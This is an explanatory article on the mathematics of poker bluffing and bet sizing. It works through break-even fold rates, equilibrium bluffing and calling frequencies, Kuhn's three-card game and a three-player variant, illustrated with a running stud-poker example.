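# Bluffing and bet sizing against an opponent who adapts

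## What is a bluff, and how does betting work?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best hand while keeping some or all of their cards hidden. A player can win by holding the best hand when the betting ends, or by betting and getting everyone else to give up first. A bluff is a bet made with a hand that would probably lose if the cards were compared, in the hope that an opponent with a better hand will give up.

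Simplified versions of poker have exact answers for how often a player should bluff and how much to bet, and mathematicians have been working them out since the 1920s. But opponents notice how a player bets and change their own play in response.

### One hand, with 100 chips in the pot

In five-card stud, a form of poker, each player ends up with four cards face up and one face down, the hole card, which only its owner may look at. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a stud hand between two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann shows a 5, a 6, a 7 and an 8. Ben shows a 2, a 3 and two kings. If Ann's hole card is a 4 or a 9, she has a straight, five cards in sequence, and wins whatever Ben's hole card is. With any other hole card, she loses to his kings.

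Before the deal, each player put in a small compulsory stake, the *ante*, so that there was something to play for. Earlier rounds of betting have raised the total in the middle of the table, the *pot*, to 100 chips, 50 from each player. One round of betting remains, and no more cards will be dealt.

Ben has the higher hand showing, so he acts first. He can *bet*, putting more chips into the pot, or *check*, staying in the hand without betting. He should check, because Ann knows whether she has him beaten. If he bet, she could fold her losing hands and take his chips with her winning ones.

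Now it is Ann's turn. If she checks too, the betting ends and both players turn up their cards for the *showdown*, where the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, say, 50 chips, Ben can *fold*, *call* or *raise*. If he folds, he gives up his hand and Ann takes the pot without having to show her hole card. If he calls, he matches her 50 and they go to a showdown for 200 chips. If he raises, he puts in the 50 and, say, 100 more, and Ann must match the extra 100 or fold. Raising makes little sense for Ben here, for the same reason that betting did not.

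The simplest way to keep accounts is to start from the moment of Ann's decision and to treat the chips already in the pot as belonging to nobody, as Ferguson and Ferguson do in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Ann's earlier 50 chips are gone whatever she does next; what matters is what she can still win or lose. Her results, in chips, are then these:

| Ann's hole card | Ann checks | Ann bets 50, Ben folds | Ann bets 50, Ben calls |
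|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 9 | +100 | +100 | +150 |
| Any other | 0 | +100 | −50 |

The chance that Ann has the straight is about 18 per cent, because eight of the 44 cards that are not face up are 4s or 9s. Ben can make a slightly better estimate because he sees his own hole card. If it is a 9, only seven of the remaining 43 cards help Ann. The earlier betting is also evidence, since Ann might not have stayed in this long with just any card. Ferguson and Ferguson assume in their model that both players arrive at the same figure, though they admit that real players would hardly ever do so. The model also leaves out "tells", the hesitations and mannerisms by which players unknowingly give their cards away.

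### Two reasons to bluff

Suppose Ann bets 50 with a 9 in the hole. This is a *value bet*, a bet made with a strong hand in the hope that an opponent with a weaker one will call. If she bets 50 with a queen in the hole, she is bluffing. Ben sees the same bet either way. According to the table, the value bet does better than checking only if he calls, and the bluff only if he folds.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern discussed bluffing at length in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They gave two motives for it, both quoted in *Bluffing as a Rational Strategy in a Simple Poker-Like Game Model* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2013). The familiar one is to give a false impression of strength when weak. Bluffs of this kind win pots that the cards alone would have lost.

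The other is the wish to give a false impression of weakness when one is strong. A bluff that gets called can do this by making the opponent more willing to call in later hands. If Ben has never seen Ann bet without a straight, he will fold whenever she bets, and her straights will each earn 100 chips instead of 150. Once he has called and found a queen, he has a reason to call again, and some of those later calls will come when Ann has a 4 or a 9. Losing 50 chips on the failed bluff can therefore help her win more with later straights.

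A player who bluffs to steal the pot wants a fold, while a player who bluffs so that her good hands get paid can accept a call, and may even profit from one in the long run. *Bayesian Poker* (2013), which describes an early poker program, similarly separates tactical aims from strategic ones. The tactical aims are to drive out better hands by over-representing one's own, and to keep weaker hands in by under-representing a strong one ("sandbagging"). The strategic aim, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to create uncertainty in the opponent's mind. The program already chose between calling and raising partly at random, which created some of that uncertainty, so its designers had it bluff outright in the last round only 5 per cent of the time.

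### Why a bluff differs from a bet on dice

The chance that Ben folds depends on what he believes about Ann, and her own play helps to form that belief. The chance of rolling a six, by contrast, is one in six however often a gambler bets on it and whatever anyone thinks of him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a traveller choosing among three bridges to show how facing an opponent who reasons differs from facing fixed risks. One bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten travellers on the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. If these are the only dangers, he should take the safe bridge, because his preference doesn't change the risks. If he is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge is the first place she would think of. Perhaps he should then risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning too and wait for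 him there. She can reproduce any argument that settles on one bridge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also separates outcomes that are "moves of nature" from outcomes that depend on another person's reasoning, and gives poker as an example of the latter.

*Bluffing Game*, a classroom exercise McAdams wrote for an MIT course on game theory for managers, shows how this affects a bluff. Player A draws a card that is good one time in three and otherwise bad. Player B gets no card. A may bet or not, and if A bets, B may call or fold. Scaled to a pot of 100 chips, the bet is 50 and the payoffs are those in the table above. The students then learn how their opponent thinks the game should be played and must say how they would respond.

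If the opponent thinks players should bet only good cards, then when she is B, she will assume that every bet means a good card and fold. A should therefore always bet, because betting a bad card wins 100 chips and checking it wins nothing. If the opponent instead thinks players should always bet, she will expect two bets in three to be made with a bad card, so she will call. Betting a bad card now loses 50 chips, so A should bet only good cards. Whether A should bluff therefore depends on what B believes, even though the cards and payoffs are the same in both cases.

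B's belief will not last either. If A bets every hand and B always folds, B never sees a bad card, because a fold ends the hand without a showdown, but she can count A's bets. A player who bets only good cards would bet five times in a row just once in 243 attempts, so B soon has good reason to suspect bluffing and may start to call. The mathematician Steven Bleiler writes in PSU Magazine (2006) that a player who never bluffs soon finds that nobody calls without a strong hand, and that a player who never calls without one invites opponents to bluff with every weak hand.

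### The terms of game theory

The *expected value* of an action is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If Ann decides to check before looking at her hole card, she wins 100 chips in 8 of 44 cases and nothing in the rest, so her check has an expected value of about 18 chips.

A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum, apart from any fee the card room takes. If we count the pot as belonging to neither player, the two players' results add up to 100 chips instead of zero, but each extra chip for Ann is still one fewer for Ben.

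A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do with every card and after every action of the opponent. Ferguson and Ferguson name two strategies for a player in Ann's position. The honest strategy bets the winning cards and checks the losing ones, and the bluff strategy bets everything. A *mixed strategy* chooses between such plans at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, Ann could bet every straight, and when she has a losing card, she could look at her watch and bet only if the second hand is in the first ten seconds of the minute. She would then bluff with one losing card in six, and Ben could not find a pattern in her bluffs.

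A smaller game, matching pennies, illustrates the remaining terms. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a chip from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a chip from the first. Neither player can safely show the same side every time. But if each shows heads half the time at random, neither can gain by doing anything else. A pair of strategies with this property is an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In a zero-sum game, the amount a player earns on average at equilibrium is the *value* of the game to that player, which is zero here. An equilibrium strategy doesn't need to be secret because, as Guazzini and Vilone note, an opponent gains nothing by learning it.

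If the second player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the first player's *best response*, the strategy that earns most against this habit, is to always show heads. She wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, for an average profit of 0.2 chips a round. This profit is the *exploitability* of the second player's strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game.

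The example also shows the risk of a best response. A player who always shows heads is completely predictable, and an opponent who notices and switches to tails will win a full chip from her every round. Her exploitability is 1, five times that of the 60 per cent habit she was trying to exploit. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of a poker program that adapts to its opponents, makes the general point that a best response earns the most against a fixed opponent but can be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged that opponent. The equilibrium player avoids this risk, but in matching pennies she wins nothing from the 60 per cent habit. She does a little better in poker, where some blunders, such as folding a hand that cannot lose, cost chips even against an opponent who is not trying to exploit them.

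### From Borel to Kuhn

Von Neumann was working on poker by 1926, according to Guazzini and Vilone, and he published a general theory of parlour games in 1928. The French mathematician Émile Borel gave poker a chapter in his 1938 book on games of chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book has a section of more than 30 pages on poker, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes. Borel and von Neumann both studied models in which each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards. In 1950 Harold Kuhn, at Princeton, kept the cards but cut the pack to three. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn observed that people generally thought the psychology of bluffing made the game impossible to analyse mathematically, but he thought the only obstacle was the amount of computation. Others analysed single situations from real play. Ann and Ben's hand is an example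 of a type that Friedman analysed in 1971 and Cutler, who called it "basic endgame", analysed in 1976.

### The bet as a fraction of the pot

Most of these authors count in antes, and their numbers are hard to compare until one converts them. What matters for strategy is the size of the bet relative to the pot. Multiply every stake in Ann and Ben's hand by ten and neither of them has any reason to play differently. The natural measure is therefore the *bet size*, written *s*, which is the bet divided by the pot as it stood before the bet:

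*s* = bet ÷ pot

Ann's bet of 50 chips into a pot of 100 makes *s* = 0.5. A pot-sized bet of 100 would make *s* = 1, and a bet of 200 would make *s* = 2. If Ben calls the 50 and the game has another round of betting, a bet of 50 into the new pot of 200 would make *s* = 0.25. In Kuhn's game each player antes one unit and may bet one unit, so the pot is two and *s* = 0.5. In Ferguson and Ferguson's account of Borel and von Neumann, both players ante one unit and the bet is *B*, so *s* = *B*/2.

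The rules of the game limit how large *s* can be. Fixed-limit poker sets the size of each bet in advance. Pot-limit poker allows an opening bet of any size up to the pot, so *s* cannot exceed 1. In no-limit poker, a player may bet all her remaining chips, but the effective maximum is the smaller of the two players' stacks, because neither player can lose more chips than they have left. If Ann has 1,000 chips left and Ben has 300, the largest effective bet is 300, or *s* = 3.

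## When does a single bluff make money?

Suppose Ann has missed her straight. Checking wins her nothing, while betting 50 chips wins her 100 if Ben folds and loses her 50 if he calls. Assume for now that she knows the probability *f* that he folds, though in a real game she could only guess it.

Her average profit is 100*f* − 50(1 − *f*) chips. If Ben folds half the time, each bluff earns her 25 chips on average, even though every second one fails. Measured in pots, the profit from a hopeless bluff of size *s* is

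profit = *f* − (1 − *f*)*s*

The *break-even fold rate* is the value of *f* at which this profit is zero:

*f* = *s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

| Bet into a pot of 100 | *s* | Break-even fold rate | Profit if the opponent folds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 20% | +50 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 33.3% | +40 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | +20 |
| 200 | 2 | 66.7% | −20 |
| 300 | 3 | 75% | −60 |

A small bluff can fail most of the time and still make money. Card Player's *Thoughts on Game Theory* gives the example of an opponent who folds 40 per cent of the time to a quarter-pot bet. Betting any two cards against him makes an immediate profit, averaging 25 chips per bet when the pot is 100. People seem to prefer somewhat larger bluffs. In the simulated online hands of *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?*, the average bluff was about 210 dollars into a pot of 302, which breaks even if the opponent folds 41 per cent of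 the time.

### Bluffs that can still win after a call

A player who bets before the last card has arrived may be behind now and still end up with the best hand. Poker players call this a *semi-bluff*. Let *e* be the chance of winning after a call, and assume that no more betting follows. When the opponent calls, the bettor wins the pot and his matching bet with probability *e*, and otherwise loses her own bet:

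profit = *f* + (1 − *f*)[*e*(1 + *s*) − (1 − *e*)*s*]

Suppose the pot is 100, the bet is 100 and *e* = 20 per cent. When called, the bettor wins 200 chips one time in five and loses 100 four times in five, for an average loss of 40 chips. She breaks even when 100*f* = 40(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 28.6 per cent. A bluff of the same size with no chance of winning after a call loses 100 chips when called, so it needs *f* = 50 per cent to break even.

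MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic Strategy*, a set of slides from a 2015 poker course, makes the same comparison for a bet of 150 into a pot of 350 in Texas hold'em, where each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. If the bettor has no chance of winning after a call, she needs her opponent to fold 30 per cent of the time to break even. If she holds four cards in sequence and any of eight cards will complete her straight, she has about a 16 per cent chance of completing it with one card to come, and she needs folds only 12 per cent of the time. If her chance of winning after a call is 23 per cent, she needs no folds.

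The slides also give a shortcut for use at the table, which lowers the required fold rate by about 1.5 points for every percentage point of winning chance. This makes many bluffs look better than they are. For a pot-sized bet, 1.5 is the average reduction as the winning chance rises from zero to one in three, and the first few points of winning chance reduce the requirement by much less than the last few. With *e* at 20 per cent, the shortcut gives a required fold rate of 20 per cent instead of 28.6. For the slides' own example of a 450 bet into a pot of 775 with a 16 per cent chance of winning, it gives 13 per cent, while the exact answer is about 19. If the opponent folds 15 per cent of the time, that bet looks profitable by the shortcut but loses about 38 chips on average.

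### The alternative to bluffing

So far we have only asked whether a bluff earns more than giving up, which earns nothing. That is the right comparison for Ann with her missed straight, and for a player facing a bet with a hand too weak to call, who must either raise as a bluff or fold. But a player who can check may win the pot without betting.

In the earlier example of a pot-sized bet with *e* = 20 per cent, if the hand would also win 20 per cent of the time after a check, checking is worth 20 chips. Betting is better only if 100*f* − 40(1 − *f*) > 20, which means the opponent has to fold more than 42.9 per cent of the time. If he folds 35 per cent of the time, the bet makes a profit of 9 chips, 11 fewer than checking.

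Even 42.9 per cent is usually too low, because opponents call with their better hands and fold their worse ones, so a hand tends to win less often after a call than after a check. Billingham shows this in *Bluffing and exploitation*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, using a pack of three cards: an ace, a king and a queen. A player with the king is ahead half the time. If he bets, his opponent folds the queen and calls with the ace, so he never wins after a call. In a pot of 100 chips, showing down the king without a bet is worth 50 chips on average, while betting 50 is worth only 25.

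The same thing happens with a full pack. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare considers a player who bets all her chips before the shared cards appear, with the better half of her possible hands. If the opponent calls with everything, she wins about 60 per cent of the showdowns. If he calls with the better half of his hands, she wins 50 per cent, and if he calls only with a pair of aces, she wins 17 per cent. The fold rate and her chance of winning after a call both depend on which hands the opponent calls with, so they can't be estimated separately.

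Suppose all the cards are out and Ann can beat the weakest 20 per cent of the hands Ben might hold. She bets 100 into a pot of 100, and he folds the weakest 60 per cent. Out of 100 cases, 20 of the folds gain her nothing because she was already winning. The other 40 folds each win her a pot of 100 that she would have lost, and the 40 calls each lose her 100. The gains and losses cancel, so Ben must fold 60 per cent of the time for betting to do as well as checking. That is far above the 42.9 per cent she would get by assuming that her hand wins equally often against the hands he folds and the hands he calls with. That assumption suits a hand that still needs one particular card to win, because that card will often beat strong and weak hands alike.

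This is the reasoning behind the common advice to bluff with hands that cannot win a showdown. *PokerSkill* (2026), a set of written instructions that lets a language model play poker, includes it as a rule for the last round. The professional Gavin Griffin endorses it in Card Player's *Turning Showdown Value Into A Bluff*, then describes two hands in which he broke it because he thought his opponents had slightly better cards and would fold them. One opponent folded, and the other called after thinking for a long time.

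### Bluffing into several opponents

A bluff against two players works only if both fold. If each folds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both fold 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A pot-sized bluff into 100 chips that earns an average of 20 chips against one such player therefore loses an average of 28 against two. To break even with a bluff of this size, the bettor needs each player to fold 71 per cent of the time against two opponents, and 79 per cent against three.

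In Card Player, Steve Zolotow gives a similar example in which each opponent folds 70 per cent of the time. A pot-sized bluff into 100 chips then earns an average of 40 against one opponent, but loses 2 against two and about 32 against three. A very small bluff can make money against more opponents. A column on Poker1 uses the example of a bet of 10 into a pot of 100, which breaks even if it works once in eleven tries. If each opponent calls half the time, three opponents all fold once in eight tries and four all fold once in sixteen, so the bluff makes money against three but loses money against four.

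Real opponents don't decide independently, however, and a crowd can make each of them more cautious. *Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (2013) describes an analysis of hands from a gambling site, in which players folded more often before the shared cards were dealt when more people were at the table, and much more often once somebody had raised. Those players were deciding whether to enter a pot at all, so the result is only indirect evidence about bluffs later in the hand. In *Chances Are*, Zolotow describes a case from later in the hand, in which a player with a strong pair bets, another calls quickly, and a third raises as a semi-bluff. Zolotow expects the player with the pair to fold frequently because he now has to worry about two opponents.

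Miller, in *Bluffing In Multi-Way Pots*, goes further and calls the usual advice against such bluffs simplistic. In his experience of Las Vegas games, players in a crowded pot assume somebody has a very strong hand, and they believe anyone who bets as if they had it. In his example, he bets 80 into 200 against three opponents, expecting two to fold and one to call with a middling hand. If his own hand doesn't improve on the last card, he bets 300 into 340, which needs folds 47 per cent of the time. Miller is sure it succeeds far more often than that, though he offers no counts. But his large bet faces only one opponent, because the smaller bet has already removed the other two, so the plan fits the multiplication rule better than his criticism of the usual advice suggests.

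### What makes an opponent fold?

Players fold weak hands, and earlier betting can reveal that a hand is weak. In a hand from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the opponent has shown no strength for three rounds, and a player with a worthless 10 and 5 bets 250 into a pot of 375. The bluff breaks even if the opponent folds 40 per cent of the time, and earns about 219 on average if the opponent folds 75 per cent of the time. However, the lecturer cautions that an opponent who has shown so much weakness is probably expecting a bluff.

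A bluff is more believable if the bettor would have played a strong hand the same way. In another hand from that lecture, the last shared card is the third diamond, so anyone with two diamonds has a *flush*, five cards of one suit. The bluffer has only called so far, as a player hoping for a diamond would have, and the opponent's check suggests that he fears a flush.

Even an opponent who plays well should fold more when the bettor is likely to be strong. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, had a computer solve 300,000 small poker games with different mixtures of strong and weak hands. They started from the calling rate at which a hopeless bluff breaks even, which is 50 per cent for a pot-sized bet. In a simple approximation to the solutions, this rate falls by half a percentage point for every point by which the bettor's chance of holding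 the better hand exceeds 50 per cent. If that chance is 70 per cent, the opponent should call a pot-sized bet only about 40 per cent of the time, so a hopeless bluff into a 100-chip pot earns about 20 chips on average.

A larger bet also gives the opponent more reason to fold, because it makes calling more expensive. To break even, a call must win 25 per cent of the time against a half-pot bet and 43 per cent against a bet of three times the pot, according to Little's *Learning The Required Poker Math*. But the bettor needs more folds when she bets more. If Ben folds 60 per cent of the time to a bet of 100, Ann earns 20 chips per bluff. To earn as much with a bet of 200, she needs him to fold 73 per cent of the time.

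### Errors in the estimate

With 100 chips in the pot, every percentage point by which *f* falls short of Ann's estimate costs her 1 + *s* chips on a bluff that cannot win if called. This is 1.5 chips for a half-pot bet, 2 for a pot-sized bet and 4 for a bet of three times the pot. If she makes a pot-sized bluff expecting Ben to fold 60 per cent of the time and he folds only 45 per cent, she loses 10 chips on average instead of making 20. The error costs less if she can still win after a call. When *e*, her chance of doing so, is 20 per cent, each point costs 1.4 chips on a pot-sized bet instead of 2.

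Errors of this size are easy to make. If Ann has seen Ben fold to 12 of 20 similar bets, she estimates that he folds 60 per cent of the time, but chance alone will typically put that estimate off by 11 points either way. An 11-point error changes the expected profit on a pot-sized bluff by 22 chips, which is more than the profit she hopes to make. Fold rates can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the cards. *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces* reports an experiment in which people called about six percentage points less often against opponents with trustworthy-looking faces than against those with neutral ones. A shift of that size would add 12 chips to the value of a pot-sized bluff.

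### The opponent chooses the fold rate

Ben, like player B in the classroom game, can lower his fold rate once Ann bluffs more, but he may be slow to do so. The poker professional Phil Galfond writes in *How Understanding Your Player Pool Can Boost Your Winrate* that many players who fold too much on the last round don't know it, and that players at a live table see few showdowns to learn from. If an opponent folds 70 per cent of the time to half-pot bets, each hopeless bluff earns 55 chips. If he grows suspicious and folds only 60 per cent of the time, it still earns 40.

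But the profit disappears if Ben starts calling often enough. Little advises betting every bluff when an opponent folds more often than the break-even rate. If Ann follows this advice, she bets 50 chips with every hand, but she has a straight only 18 per cent of the time. Once Ben realises this, he should call every time, which earns him about 114 chips a hand on average. Ann then loses about 14 chips a hand, when she could have made 18 by always checking.

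## Why must a good player bluff, and how often?

Ann earns the same amount whatever Ben does if she bluffs at a certain rate, between never bluffing and betting every hand. Ferguson and Ferguson calculate this rate for Basic Endgame, the simplified model of her stud hand.

In this game, the bettor holds a sure winner with probability *w* and a sure loser otherwise. Both players know *w*, but only the bettor knows which hand she has. She may check or bet a fixed amount, and if she bets, her opponent may call or fold. Real hands rarely fit this model exactly, but Card Player gives a close example from Texas hold'em. Three of the five shared cards are spades, the opponent has a flush with the king, and the bettor has the ace of spades. If her other card is also a spade, she has the higher flush. Otherwise, she can win only if he folds.

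### The payoffs

The bettor should always bet her winners, because a bet wins at least the pot while a check wins only the pot. This leaves her with the honest strategy (bet only winners) and the bluff strategy (bet everything). Her average results follow as fractions of the pot, with chips in brackets for a pot of 100, a bet of 100 and *w* = 1/4.

| | Ben folds to every bet | Ben calls every bet |
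|---|---|---|
| Ann bets only winners | *w* (25) | *w*(1 + *s*) (50) |
| Ann bets everything | 1 (100) | *w*(1 + *s*) − (1 − *w*)*s* (−25) |

With these numbers, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching, as in the classroom game. In equilibrium, the players must therefore mix their actions, at frequencies that give each player the same expected payoff from either action.

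Suppose Ben calls with probability *c*. Ann's bluffs then earn (1 − *c*) − *cs* on average, and checking a loser earns nothing. She is indifferent between the two when

*c* = 1 ÷ (1 + *s*)

This is the *equilibrium calling rate*, also known as the minimum defence frequency. Ben folds the rest of the time, so a bluff that cannot win if called breaks exactly even.

Now suppose Ann bets a losing hand with probability *b*. Ben faces a winner with probability *w* and a bluff with probability (1 − *w*)*b*. If he calls, he loses *s* to the winner but wins 1 + *s* from the bluff, since he collects both the pot and her bet. Folding earns him nothing. He is indifferent when (1 − *w*)*b*(1 + *s*) = *ws*, which gives

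*b* = [*s* ÷ (1 + *s*)] × [*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)]

Friedman published both results in 1971, in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*. He set the bet to 1 and the pot to *K*, so *s* = 1/*K*. His example is a pot-limit game in which the bettor has a winning hand a quarter of the time. When she has a losing hand, she should bluff with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and her opponent should call half the time.

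Ann's bluffing rate and Ben's calling rate each depend on the other player's payoffs, which is why *w* appears in her formula but not in his. A bluff risks the same amount to win the same pot however rarely Ann has a winning hand, so Ben must call at the same rate to make it unprofitable.

### Where the profit comes from

If Ann plays 24 hands of Friedman's example, each with a pot of 100 chips, she will have six winners and 18 losers on average. She bets all six winners and bluffs with three of the losers.

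If Ben folds every time, her nine bets win nine pots, or 900 chips. If he calls every time, the six winners earn 200 each and the three bluffs lose 100 each, which again makes 900. Either way she averages 37.5 chips a hand, compared with 25 if she never bets. In general, her share of the pot is

*w*(1 + 2*s*) ÷ (1 + *s*)

Ben can't reduce this amount by calling more or less often, but he can affect which hands earn it. If he always folds, her three bluffs earn 300 chips more than they would have without a bet. If he always calls, the bluffs lose 300 and her winning hands earn 600 more.

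At equilibrium Ben calls half the time. Her bluffs then win 100 chips as often as they lose 100, so they average zero, the same as checking. Her whole gain comes from her winning hands, which average 150 chips instead of 100. But they earn the extra 50 only because she also bluffs. If she stopped bluffing, Ben could fold to every bet and hold her to 25 chips a hand. This is the calculation behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive for bluffing.

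In McAdams's classroom game, where one card in three is good and the bet is half the pot, player A should bluff with one in six bad cards, and player B should call two in three bets. A then averages 44.4 chips a hand, compared with 33.3 if A never bets.

### When the opponent should always fold

The formula for *b* gives a probability above 1 when *w* is greater than (1 + *s*)/(1 + 2*s*), which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet and three quarters for a half-pot bet. At or above this threshold, Ann should bet every hand and Ben should always fold, so she wins the whole pot.

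For example, if she has a winner three quarters of the time, 24 hands contain 18 winners and six losers. Even if she bets the pot with all 24, a caller wins 200 chips six times and loses 100 chips 18 times. Calling isn't worthwhile because she has too few losing hands.

Ganzfried and Chiswick found that the best calling rate falls gradually as the bettor's hands get stronger. In Basic Endgame, by contrast, the calling rate against a pot-sized bet stays at 50 per cent until *w* reaches two thirds and then drops to zero. Ferguson and Ferguson therefore warn the caller to check which side of the threshold *w* is on before using the formula.

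### A third of the bets, not half

We can express Ann's bluffing rate in several ways, and they are easy to mix up. In Friedman's example she bluffs with one *losing hand* in six, which is one *hand* in eight and one *bet* in three. The last of these is the *bluff share*, the fraction of her bets that are bluffs. It depends only on the size of the bet:

bluff share = *s* ÷ (1 + 2*s*)

| Bet into a pot of 100 | *s* | Bluff share | Bluffs per value bet | Equilibrium calling rate |
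|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 16.7% | 1 to 5 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25% | 1 to 3 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 33.3% | 1 to 2 | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 40% | 2 to 3 | 33.3% |
| 300 | 3 | 42.9% | 3 to 4 | 25% |

Larger bets allow more bluffs, but the opponent should still call them less often because each call costs more.

On the last round, a third of pot-sized bets should be bluffs, though the figure is often mistaken for half. In Card Player's *Two Concepts from Game Theory that Every Poker Player Should Know* (2018), Zolotow writes that a player who bets the pot should be "evenly divided between value bets and bluffs", although his own table gives the correct figure of 33 per cent. One half is how often a pot-sized bluff must work to break even, how often the opponent should call, and the correct ratio of bluffs to value bets.

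The error comes from forgetting that the caller also wins the bet. Ann risks 100 to win 100, so her bluff must succeed half the time, but Ben risks 100 to win 200, so his call must succeed only a third of the time. Similarly, a caller facing a 25-chip bet into a pot of 100 wins 125 when he is right, so he can be wrong five times out of six without losing money overall. The column makes the same mistake in this example and gives the figure as four times out of five.

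If half of a player's bets are bluffs, an opponent who notices can wipe out her gain from betting by always calling. In the 24-hand example, Ann would make six bluffs to go with her six value bets. If Ben always calls, she wins 1,200 chips and loses 600, an average of 25 chips a hand, which is what she would have won by never betting. The same is true at every bet size, because the equal numbers of bluffs and value bets cancel and she wins only the pots that her cards would have won anyway. The bluff share therefore approaches one half as the bet grows, but never reaches it.

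In her stud hand, Ann can use her hole card instead of her watch to bluff at the correct rate. Eight hole cards, the 4s and 9s, give her a straight. If she bets the pot, she needs four bluffing cards as well, so she could bluff whenever she has a queen in the hole and check her other losing hands. Ben gains nothing from knowing her plan unless his own hole card is a 4, a 9 or a queen, because then he knows that one of her betting cards is missing. She would average about 27 chips a hand with this plan, compared with 18 if she never bet.

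### Kuhn's three-card game

In Basic Endgame, only one player can bet and the other has no private information. In Kuhn's game, both players can bet, and each receives one private card from a pack of three. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a program that learns to exploit weak poker players, labels the cards jack, queen and king. The first player may check or bet half the pot. If she checks, the second player may check or bet the same amount. A player who faces a bet may only call or fold.

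Obviously, nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. Betting the queen is pointless because the jack will fold and the king will call. The rest of the solution follows, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player, at the start | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability α | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
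| Queen | checks | calls with probability 1/3 + α | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3α | calls | bets | calls |

The bluffing and calling rates from Basic Endgame reappear here. Both players bet the king three times as often as the jack, so an opponent with the queen faces a bluff in a quarter of their bets. This matches the table of bluff shares for a half-pot bet. When the first player bluffs with the jack, her opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. He calls with every king and a third of his queens, so he calls two thirds of her bluffs, the same rate as in Basic Endgame.

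With these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of an ante per hand, or 2.8 chips if the pot is 100. Kuhn attributes this to her acting first. The second player's profit depends on his bluffs. If he never bets the jack, the first player can safely fold her queen whenever he bets, and she can bet all her kings. He then loses 2.8 chips a hand instead of winning 2.8, even if he calls optimally.

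The first player, by contrast, doesn't have to bluff. If α is 0, she checks every card, including the king. Checking the king works because the second player sometimes bluffs with the jack. She makes no value bets, so she doesn't need bluffs to get them called. If she bets some of her kings, though, she must bluff with the jack a third as often as she bets the king.

This freedom exists only because the bet is exactly half the pot. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante. If the bet is smaller than half the pot, the first player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). If it is between half the pot and the whole pot, she always checks at the start, and only the second player bluffs. Once the bet is as large as the pot, nobody bluffs. When a player bluffs with the jack, the opponent holds the king at least half the time and always calls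 with it, so at most half of all bluffs can succeed. A bluff larger than the pot must succeed more than half the time to profit.

The rule that larger bets allow more bluffs applies when the opponent holds only hands that beat a bluff and lose to a value bet. The calculation changes if the opponent may hold a hand that beats a value bet, as it does in games with many hand strengths.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

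Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, explain that in such games these are the equilibrium strategies. The value may be negative, as it is for Kuhn's first player. But Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that if the players take turns in each seat, an equilibrium player can't lose on average. She can still lose over a particular run of hands.

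The guarantee also holds whichever equilibrium a player chooses, so Kuhn's first player can pick any permitted value of α without telling her opponent.

All this holds only if there are two players, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and each chip is worth the same to the player who wins or loses it. Most real poker doesn't meet all three conditions. A six-player game fails the first, and tournaments also fail the last.

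### Three players

With more than two players, equilibria still exist, but if each player chooses one separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm give the example of several lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. The sellers are in equilibrium whenever they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to be evenly spaced. If each seller picks a different arrangement and takes a place from it, they will probably not be evenly spaced.

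The same thing happens in a three-player version of Kuhn's game, which adds an ace to the pack. Each player antes one unit, and a bet is one unit, a third of the pot. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a large family of equilibria by studying computer-generated strategies and then proving the pattern algebraically. In all of them, the first player begins by checking. The second player may then bluff with a jack or a queen up to a quarter of the time, if he adjusts the rest of his play to match.

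The following table gives average profits and losses, including each player's own ante, with the pot scaled to 100 chips.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, player 2 never bluffs after a check | −0.7 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| Equilibrium, player 2 bluffs as often as allowed | −1.0 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Players 2 and 3 follow different equilibria | −0.7 | −1.0 | +1.7 |

In the first two rows, player 2 earns the same whether he bluffs or not, much as bluffs earn nothing directly in Basic Endgame. But here his bluffs move about a third of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3. Player 1 is following an equilibrium strategy and can do nothing to prevent it.

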